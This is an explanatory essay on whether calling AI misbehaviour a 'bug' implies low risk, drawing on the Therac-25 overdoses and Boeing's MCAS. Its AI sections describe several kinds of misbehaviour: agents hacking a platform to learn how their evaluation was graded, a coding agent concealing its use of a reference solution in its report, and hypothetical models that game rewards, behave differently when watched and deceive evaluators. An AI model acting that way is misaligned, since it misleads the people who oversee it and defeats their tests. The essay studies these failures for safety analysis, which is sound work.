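# Deadly software failures and whether calling AI misbehaviour "just a bug" implies low risk

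## What is claimed when AI misbehaviour is called a bug?

A software bug is a defect that makes a program behave in a way its makers or users did not want. Most bugs are a nuisance, such as an app that closes by itself or a web page that loads without its pictures. A few have killed people. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave several patients massive overdoses. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight-control function named MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

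Companies and commentators now use the same word for AI systems that misbehave. The system may be a chatbot that repeats itself, or an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as files, accounts and programs) that deletes its user's work. Listeners often take the word as reassurance. Set out in steps, the reasoning behind that reassurance runs:

1. This behaviour is a bug.
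2. Bugs are ordinary, and engineers fix them.
3. So the risk is low.

The argument needs a further premise, that ordinary, fixable defects do little harm before they are fixed. Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because both existing premises can be true of a defect that kills someone the first time it appears. Engineers sometimes learn of a defect only from the damage it does. The added premise may well be true of a photo app, but it is much less obvious for a radiation machine or an AI agent that holds the passwords to a company's servers.

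### Terms

An automatic garage door illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose its specification, the written statement of what the software must do, requires the door to stop whenever something breaks a light beam across the opening. If a programmer's slip leaves the door moving, that is a coding error, because the program fails to do what its specification says. Now suppose the specification requires a check of the beam only when the door starts to close, because nobody thought of a child running in afterwards. The program can follow its specification exactly and still bring the door down on the child. That is a requirements error, because the specification itself is wrong or incomplete. Both count as bugs, though some programmers use the word only for coding errors.

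A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to an accident, such as a heavy door moving down with a child beneath it. A hazard's severity is how bad its worst credible outcome is, regardless of how likely that outcome is. A steel door falling on a child is a more severe hazard than a fabric blind doing so equally often, because only the door can crush the child. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people.

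Authority is what software can do to the world without needing a person or another device to allow it. Software that drives a door's motor directly has authority over the door, while software that only lights a lamp to tell the owner to press a button has almost none. A clutch that slips under load limits that authority whatever the program commands, and engineers call such a device or check an interlock. Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts before a person checks it. A door that opens and closes by itself throughout a two-week holiday has more autonomy than one that moves only while someone holds a switch. A system can have a lot of autonomy and little authority, such as a weather station that runs unattended for years but only records numbers.

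An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, as when a programmer asks a model to make a program pass its tests and the model rewrites the tests instead.

### Deception as an engineering problem

The best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary kind of technology is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" broadly, applying it to electricity and the internet too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) was written to clear up misreadings, and its first heading is "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

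They define misalignment as above, as an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user, and distinguish it from misuse and accidents. Misuse, unlike misalignment, involves a user with bad intentions. Misalignment differs from an accident in that the system works as its makers designed it or as its user commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what those people wanted, because it is hard to state an objective completely and correctly. Misalignment in their sense is therefore very close to the requirements error. One of their examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one area and hitting the same targets for points, without ever going on to the finish line. Its designers wanted it to race, but the reward they chose favoured collecting points.

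Deceptive alignment is harder to fit into that picture. A deceptively aligned system appears aligned during evaluation or early use, then turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. People who expect superintelligent AI see this as a time bomb, since a clever enough system would defeat any attempt to discover its real aims. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", for developers to work on before release and throughout use. They point out that developers already test powerful models for deception, that AI can help detect it as well as commit it, and that defenders can examine the internals of the system they are checking. Other defences, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, lie outside the model.

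They also class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. The term describes the kind of uncertainty, and they decline to put a number on the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bugs can do serious harm. They describe a sepsis-prediction tool, sold by the health-software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One input in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use to a tool meant to give the first warning. They also imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They think markets will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, but that safety regulation should fill any gaps.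 They also list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting safety because the harm fell on others.

They expect AI capabilities to keep growing, and their optimism rests mostly on preventing capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They propose measures such as fail-safes, automatic cut-offs, least privilege (the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs) and requiring systems to prove themselves on minor tasks before they get consequential ones. In the terms used above, they would limit authority. If a company gives a model broad authority anyway, much of their reassurance no longer applies to it.

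### Who draws the inference?

Nobody prominent appears to have argued in print from "it is a bug" to "the risk is low". Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, comes closest. A January 2026 Georgia Tech news release about his research describes the boat race as a "glitch" in the reward structure, and in it Mueller says that if a machine is doing something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. From these two premises he concludes that AI poses no threat to human existence, which is compatible with a great deal of harm. He also favours sector-by-sector rules, with bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration overseeing AI in medicine. A month later, in the Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026), he proposed renaming AI safety research "software liability research". The field would study how flaws in particular applications cause harm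 and who should pay for it. He cited the cascade of failures that followed a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. This proposal suggests that he does not consider software flaws harmless.

Companies use the word more lightly. In August 2025, people were posting replies in which Gemini, Google's chatbot, berated itself at length. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said that the company was working on a fix and that Gemini was not having that bad a day. This seems fair for a fault that stays inside a chat window, and Kilpatrick was making no claim about AI risk in general. But the article also describes a similar case from June, in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created.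 The loss was small, and it came from the model's access to files, since the self-reproach alone would have done no harm.

*Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes this inference to the public. It argues that people have correctly learned that software bugs can have disastrous consequences and that engineers can fix them, even if the repair is slow and expensive. According to the essay, people then wrongly assume that AI can be fixed the same way, when a trained model's behaviour comes from its data and not from lines of code that someone can read and correct. The essay cites no survey, and one reader replied that the people they meet rely on a vaguer conviction that humans will always control the planet. The inference is informal, and how common it is remains a guess.

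Many people who reject dramatic readings of AI misbehaviour are still alarmed by it. The clearest examples are responses to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, gained access to the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents its account of such events as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the writer Cal Newport denied that the agents had agendas of their own. On his account, a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result, sometimes for days without supervision. The model's answers are plausible text that does not reliably reflect what people would find acceptable. Newport compared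 the arrangement to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog and hoping that it will tidy the garden, and he called the deployment "spectacularly negligent" even though he attributed no harmful intent to the agents.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar argument in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, saying that the models had no intent and that OpenAI had sidelined basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra, 2026) includes both halves of the position in its title and its subtitle, "But they still pose risks."

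### Where bugs and misalignment overlap

If a bug is any unwanted behaviour caused by a defect, much misalignment must consist of bugs. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?*, published in July 2026 by Yoav Hollander, argues that bugs and misalignment overlap but neither contains the other. Hollander helped to originate coverage-driven verification, a way of testing chips and self-driving vehicles that samples systematically from the situations a system might face and tracks which of them the testers have covered.

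A medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training never included it has a bug but is not misaligned, since it only lacks an ability. Hollander calls this an implementation bug, the trained model's counterpart of a coding error. His "spec bugs" are requirements errors. In a real example from his own field, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had written down that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe. In his experience, such errors kill far more projects and people than implementation bugs do, though he offers no count.

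To map the overlap he imagines a future medical AI that diagnoses patients, proposes, starts and tracks treatment, and calls in a human doctor when necessary. He gives it six failures:

1. It marks borderline symptoms "resolved" because that raises its reward and nobody ever said or implied that this was wrong.
2. It is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners otherwise. In training, the cases with a doctor present were also the severe ones, so the model learned to respond to the doctor instead of the severity.
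3. It prescribes a treatment that is too expensive, because the reward tilts that way, and writes a reasonable clinical justification that it "means", as some clinicians talk themselves into the lucrative option.
4. It cuts corners although its instructions forbid this and it has the information to recognise the breach. The reward outweighs the rule, and it hides nothing.
5. It cuts corners and hides the fact, but only where it expects a check. Testers can often catch this by probing situations for which it had no reason to prepare.
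6. It pursues a hidden objective over many separate sessions, recognises when it is under test, and manages what the evaluators see. At the extreme it corrupts the testing machinery itself.

Hollander places the first five inside the overlap. Engineers can find them like other bugs, by testing the system in more and stranger situations, and then fix them, often by improving the specification. Strategic deception, the last item, lies outside the overlap because it makes the test results unreliable. When testers of a self-driving car stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is acceptable or the testing has stalled. A highly capable AI might also be adapting to the tests, and testers may be unable to tell which of the three explanations is true.

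Hollander tentatively compares these hypothetical cases with the behaviour that Anthropic reported in the system card (the published safety report) for its model Fable 5. He found that knowing shortcuts, like those in the middle cases, were the most prominent. In an example closer to concealment, a coding agent came across a reference solution in a project's history, used it, and gave the user a clean report that didn't mention it. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no long-range strategic deception, but Hollander adds that such deception may still account for most of the risk.

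He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the labels suggest. He too would use engineering to counter deception, for instance by searching earlier snapshots of a model for half-formed concealment, and he also wants monitoring and containment. But he is much less confident that it will work. The main question is how far anyone can trust test results from a system that may recognise the test. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by relying on inspection of the model's internals and on safeguards elsewhere, neither of which depends entirely on the model behaving well in tests.

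### Cause and harm

Hollander orders his six failures by how they arise, which is a poor guide to how many patients each would hurt. The most bug-like failure is marking borderline symptoms "resolved". Adding a sentence to the specification might fix it, but until then it could send home a patient in the early stages of sepsis. A deceptive system that could only print suggestions for a sceptical doctor might do less damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise orders AI failures from ordinary errors, through strategic misbehaviour in pursuit of a goal, to lasting malign objectives. It notes that even the ordinary errors "can cause serious harm".

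What caused a failure is a separate question from how much harm it can do. Someone who says "it's just a bug" is explaining the cause, but the listener takes the remark to be about harm.

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim properly. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did, and the child was wearing a hat. The two causes would need quite different repairs, and the essay judges the drone that cannot aim to be much safer, since it kills only by coincidence. But the severity is the same whichever the cause, since a child dies in both cases, and it depends on the drone's weapon and its authority to fire.

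## Why did one programming error kill patients on the Therac-25 but not on the Therac-20?

The Therac-25 shared some of its software with an older radiation machine, the Therac-20. The shared code included a programming error that led to the deaths of two Therac-25 patients in Texas in 1986. The same error blew fuses on a Therac-20 in Chicago. The software had much more control over the beam on the Therac-25, so comparing the two machines is close to an experiment on how much the harm from a fault depends on the software's control.

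Most public knowledge of the accidents comes from Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher, and Clark Turner, a computer scientist and attorney, worked from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators. They could not get detailed information about how the manufacturer developed its software, so they had to infer most of that process.

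### The turntable

Both machines were linear accelerators, which speed up electrons into a high-energy beam. The electrons can treat a tumour near the skin directly, but to reach deeper tissue the machine fires them at a target that gives off X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, developed the Therac-20 with a French firm, CGR, and then developed the Therac-25 alone. The Therac-25 went on sale in late 1982, and hospitals installed eleven.

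A turntable inside the Therac-25 moves the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In the electron position, scanning magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the beam hits the target, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-rays. The beam should never come on in the third position, called the field-light position, which holds a mirror and a light that show the operator where the beam will fall.

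X-ray mode needs an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron mode does, because the filter absorbs so much of the beam. The main hazard is therefore that the machine fires the full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong place, where nothing weakens the beam before it reaches the patient.

The Therac-20 descended from a machine that hospitals had used without a computer. Its designers added a computer for convenience and kept the mechanical interlocks and the independent circuits that monitored the scanning. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that protective hardware. Software both moved the turntable and checked that it was in position. One of the remaining automatic protections shut off the beam after three high readings in a row, but this took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a beam of that strength to do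 fatal damage.

### Six overdoses

The table is based on Leveson and Turner, except for the first patient's later death, which the journalist Barbara Wade Rose reported in *Fatal Dose* (1994). A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half of people exposed. The overdoses in the table hit smaller areas of the body, where the effect depends on which tissue is exposed.

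| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm; died in a road accident in 1990 |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in the later Yakima case | Chronic ulcer and dead tissue, which surgeons repaired; survived |
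| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April, already terminally ill with cancer |

On this evidence the overdoses killed three people, although the last of them was already dying. Published counts differ, and *Medical Radiation*, Davidz and Brackett's entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, puts the number at five. Five of the six patients had died by 1990, but they include the Hamilton patient, whose autopsy gave cancer as the cause of death, and the woman who died in a road accident.

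### Eight seconds in Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The center had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added that shortcut after operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. The screen then showed the values as verified and the beam as ready.

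Several parts of the program ran at the same time and passed information to one another through shared memory. According to the explanation that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Leveson and Turner tried to clarify, events inside the machine went roughly like this:

1. The operator entered "x". The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
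2. The cursor reached the bottom of the screen, and another routine recorded that data entry was complete.
3. The operator went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom, all within the eight seconds.
4. The magnet routine should have noticed the edit. But its check for edits worked only during the first of several short delays, because the program cleared the necessary flag too early.
5. A separate routine read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
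6. Once the magnets were ready, the data-entry routine found the entry marked complete and exited for good. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.

The program appears not to have compared the beam settings with the turntable's position. The error was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. Fast typing triggered it, and the operator had become fast through practice.

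The beam came on at X-ray strength with no target or filter in its path and no scanning to spread it. Later simulations estimated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across.

The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to its side listed this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no manual with a fuller explanation. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display wrongly showed an underdose, with 6 units delivered out of 202, because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers that measure the dose.

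The machine had also classed the fault as a "treatment pause", which let the operator resume by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed. A more serious "suspend" would have forced her to reset the machine. She pressed "P" because she was used to frequent stoppages that had never caused anything worse than delay. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 low-dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator's training had also led her to believe that an overdose was virtually impossible. She was in a separate room, where the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was getting up from the table for help when the beam hit him a second time.

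AECL sent two engineers, who spent a day testing the machine and could not produce Malfunction 54. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and the message appeared again. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, retyped the prescription with her until they found that a fast edit triggered the malfunction. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

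### The same error in Chicago

Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation center, heard about the Tyler fault and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. At first he could not reproduce it. But he had noticed that, ever since the center acquired the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began practising on it, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then stopped for months. The students made all sorts of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented, found that particular editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and concluded that the same bug was responsible. The Therac-20's independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

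Operators in Chicago repeatedly triggered the error on the Therac-20, and the hardware stopped it each time by blowing fuses. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two machines' safety records, because a clean record could have meant that the Therac-20's operators never triggered the error. The same error was a nuisance on the Therac-20 but killed patients on the Therac-25, which had no equivalent circuit.

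The two machines differed in more than their safety circuits, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The Therac-25 reached higher energies and accelerated its electrons differently. CGR's staff adapted the older software for the Therac-20, while AECL wrote a separate program for the Therac-25 that borrowed routines from it. The Chicago evidence also comes from only one machine and does not show how often such circuits fail. The comparison does not excuse the programming, since a correct data-entry routine would have saved both Tyler patients too. The deaths required both the error and the lack of anything to stop it, and the comparison cannot show how much each was to blame.

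The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid the defect. For as long as the Chicago center owned its Therac-20, the staff saw fuses blow with no known cause. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until the shared bug came to light. AECL had moved code away from the hardware that made its faults harmless, so the case is a counterexample to the common assumption that reused software is safer because it has had so much use. In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argued from this case that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, since its safety depends on the system in which it runs.

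### A counter that returned to zero

The 1987 overdose in Yakima came from a different error. The patient was due to receive 86 rads in total from two small film exposures to check his position and a 79-rad X-ray treatment. After the film exposures, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the X-ray position.

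While the program waited for an operator to finish setting up, it ran one short routine several hundred times, adding one to a number in memory each time. The program checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero. The number occupied a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th run. The operator happened to give the "set" command at just that moment, and the program skipped the check. The full beam came on with the turntable still in the field-light position, and the mirror scattered it onto the patient's chest. The console showed no dose, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P".

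AECL described the repair as simple. The program would store a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one on each run. A professor of computer engineering told Rose that undergraduates at the University of Toronto are routinely warned about this kind of mistake. It was a very ordinary bug, and easy to fix once the overdose had revealed it.

Rose writes that the counter also caused the Hamilton overdose and the first overdose at Yakima, but Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can now determine which errors caused the first three overdoses. They do report speculation that the counter caused the Hamilton accident, and they note that the two Yakima patients had similar striped burns.

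### The maker's assurances

After the first overdose, in Marietta, the hospital physicist Tim Still phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without scanning it. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not. He later told Rose that when he raised the matter with colleagues, someone from AECL called to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. Even after the patient sued that autumn, AECL did not investigate.

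AECL investigated the Hamilton overdose but could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected one of three switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer, so they changed the design to tolerate the failure of any one switch. In September 1985, AECL told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But it conceded in its report to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause.

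In *Safeware* (1995), Leveson guesses at where the number came from. Such a switch typically fails about once in 100,000 times. If an accident now needed one more switch to fail, multiplying by that chance would make the calculated risk 100,000 times smaller. That calculation would have been sound for an accident that began with a switch failure, but it left out the software. AECL's original safety analysis, in 1983, also excluded programming errors, and it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no justification.

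The claim affected how people investigated injuries. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff looked for explanations other than an overdose, and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had ruled one out because of the promised improvement. They still asked AECL, which replied in February 1986 with two pages of technical reasons why the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". AECL added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. The first Tyler accident happened less than a month later. According to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff said then that they knew of no earlier overdoses.

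In the autumn of 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one and to make dose-rate faults end a treatment instead of pausing it. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three, but installed no independent interlock. A Vancouver clinic added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. Before treating anyone with its machine, a Toronto hospital fitted a monitor that could cut off an excessive dose.

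AECL first responded to the Tyler error with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then proposed correcting the editing error and adding a circuit to shut off the beam after a single strong pulse. In September 1986 the company wrote that this plan improved safety by "many orders of magnitude". The FDA was still asking for revisions, and no hospital had the changes, when the counter error occurred at Yakima in January 1987.

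An AECL quality assurance manager later said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the Yakima overdose. If he was right, those changes would have protected against the counter error even though AECL designed them before anyone knew of it. Fixing only the Tyler bug would not have prevented the overdose, because the counter error was in a different part of the program.

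In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. By July AECL's plan for fixing the machine had gone through five revisions. It included repairs to both known errors and more than twenty other software changes. It also added an independent hardware shut-off, a device to show the operator the turntable's exact position, and protection against turning on the beam while the turntable was in the field-light position. Any fault in the dose system would now suspend the treatment, and the operator would have to enter everything again.

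### Blaming the bug

Many accounts attribute the deaths only to the programming. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the Therac-25 recall in *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* (1989). The entry lists only two software defects under "cause" and "Patient death" under "health consequences". Both are accurate, and a short table entry has little room for more.

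Leveson and Turner call it misleading and even dangerous to blame the accidents on software error alone, because of the remedies this suggests. If software error is the whole cause, the only ways to prevent another accident are to write perfect software, which is impossible, or to keep software out of such machines, which they consider too pessimistic. They also blame AECL's failure to follow up reports of injury, its confidence in unrealistic risk estimates, and its removal of interlocks, which allowed a software fault to cause an accident by itself. They think AECL's programming practices were probably poor too. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a supplement to their article, describes a program that one person wrote over several years, with very little documentation. AECL told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, it explained that this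 meant 2,700 hours of use.

Leveson and Turner's view of AECL's programming rests partly on inference, because they never saw the company's internal records and could learn nothing about the programmer's background. They have much firmer evidence for their conclusion that there will always be another bug, so a safe design has to assume one. AECL changed the switches after the Hamilton accident and declared the machine safer, but the Tyler overdoses followed. It then disabled a key and prepared a correction for the editing error, but an unrelated error injured a patient in Yakima. Leveson and Turner also point out that most computer-related accidents, unlike those with the Therac-25, come from errors in the requirements rather than the code.

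The final plan corrected the known errors and added the interlocks at the same time, so the machine's later record could not show which change protected patients more. The FDA did not wait for proof that the program was free of errors. Ed Miller, who directed its division of standards enforcement, wrote in 1987 that the agency could not be absolutely certain that every software problem capable of causing a wrong dose had been found, but he was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences when something failed.

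## How did Boeing's MCAS come to crash two airliners?

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX sent two airliners into fatal dives while working largely as its designers had specified, whereas the Therac-25's program did things its programmer never intended. The main fault in MCAS was in its requirements rather than its code.

### Bigger engines and a lighter control column

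In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The 737, which dates from 1967, sits low to the ground. The previous version's engines had only 17 inches of clearance, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward.

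This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules require the pilot's control column to resist firmly as an aircraft nears a stall, but in a few such manoeuvres the MAX's column felt lighter than the rules allow. The aircraft does not normally fly in these conditions, according to a review of the MAX by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), which certifies US aircraft. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. Indonesia's transport safety committee gives a second motive in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash (KNKT, 2019). Pilots would have needed simulator training if the MAX had handled differently from its predecessor.

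MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels, called elevators, at the back of the stabiliser. To avoid pulling or pushing all the time, they also "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser with electric switches. MCAS tilted it too, in this sequence:

1. The pilot is flying by hand, with the wing flaps up.
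2. A flight computer reads the angle of attack from one sensor, a vane on the side of the nose. The aircraft has two, but MCAS used only one per flight.
3. If the reading is too high, MCAS tilts the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. The pilot uses the trim switches to bring the nose back up, which resets MCAS.
5. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS pushes the nose down again if the reading is still too high.

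The sequence ends once the nose comes down if the sensor is working, but it can go on indefinitely if the sensor always reads too high, with each correction by the pilot setting up the next command. Each command also moved the stabiliser further from its current position, so the movements could add up. If each command tilts it 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the aircraft is 1 degree out of trim after the first round and 3 degrees after the third. Eventually the elevators can no longer compensate, however hard the pilot pulls.

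### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the column. Boeing left these protections off the MAX, much as AECL had reused Therac-20 routines without the Therac-20's protective circuits.

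The first MCAS design for the MAX worked only at high speed, required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and could tilt the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. In the version that went into service, a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

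The two figures overstate the change a little, because a tail surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that reviewed the certification for the FAA, still considered the change important. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes MCAS as evolving from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

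Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category too low to require a detailed analysis of how a single failure might cause one. The KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests for this hazard assessment had tried an unwanted stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees, but never the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command after its redesign. The tests also did not include repeated activations or the false cockpit warnings that a broken sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but decided they were no worse than a single one because the pilot would use the trim to counter each one.

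Some engineers asked about the risk of a faulty sensor. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that he did not think the repeated activations were a safety matter, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Those at a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed.

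### The pilot as the safeguard

After the first crash, a Boeing official told pilots that a single failure could not defeat MCAS because the trained pilot was part of the system. That meant Boeing was relying on the pilot to do the job of an interlock.

That made the pilot's speed important. FAA guidance allowed about a second to recognise a failure and three more to start correcting it, and Boeing assumed a response within four seconds. The KNKT reports that MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, which is 0.27 degrees a second. From that rate it is possible to work out how far a single command would get before the pilot responded:

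| Pilot's response time | Movement with a limit of 0.6 degrees | Movement with a limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 seconds | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Under the original limit, a command ended after 2.2 seconds, before most pilots would have reacted, so a slow pilot was no worse off than a fairly quick one. A full command under the new limit took just over nine seconds, and the damage depended heavily on how soon the pilot stepped in. The larger limit therefore gave MCAS more authority and made the aircraft's safety depend more on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

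Boeing had evidence against that assumption from the start of the programme. In 2012 two of its test pilots each faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a tight high-speed turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and called the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

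This was a single slow response, and the high-speed turn made any given movement of the stabiliser more dangerous. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, Michael Teal, told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did nothing. The test pilot did act, but too slowly. He was also a professional working in a simulator, without the confusing alarms that a failed sensor produces.

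### Three flights

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. That night the aircraft took off for Jakarta with 182 passengers. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, began at once and continued for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain noticed that his speed and altitude displays were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back.

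After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser and turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. He later turned it back on, but the movements resumed almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel all the way to Jakarta. They had never heard of MCAS and, according to the KNKT, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening.

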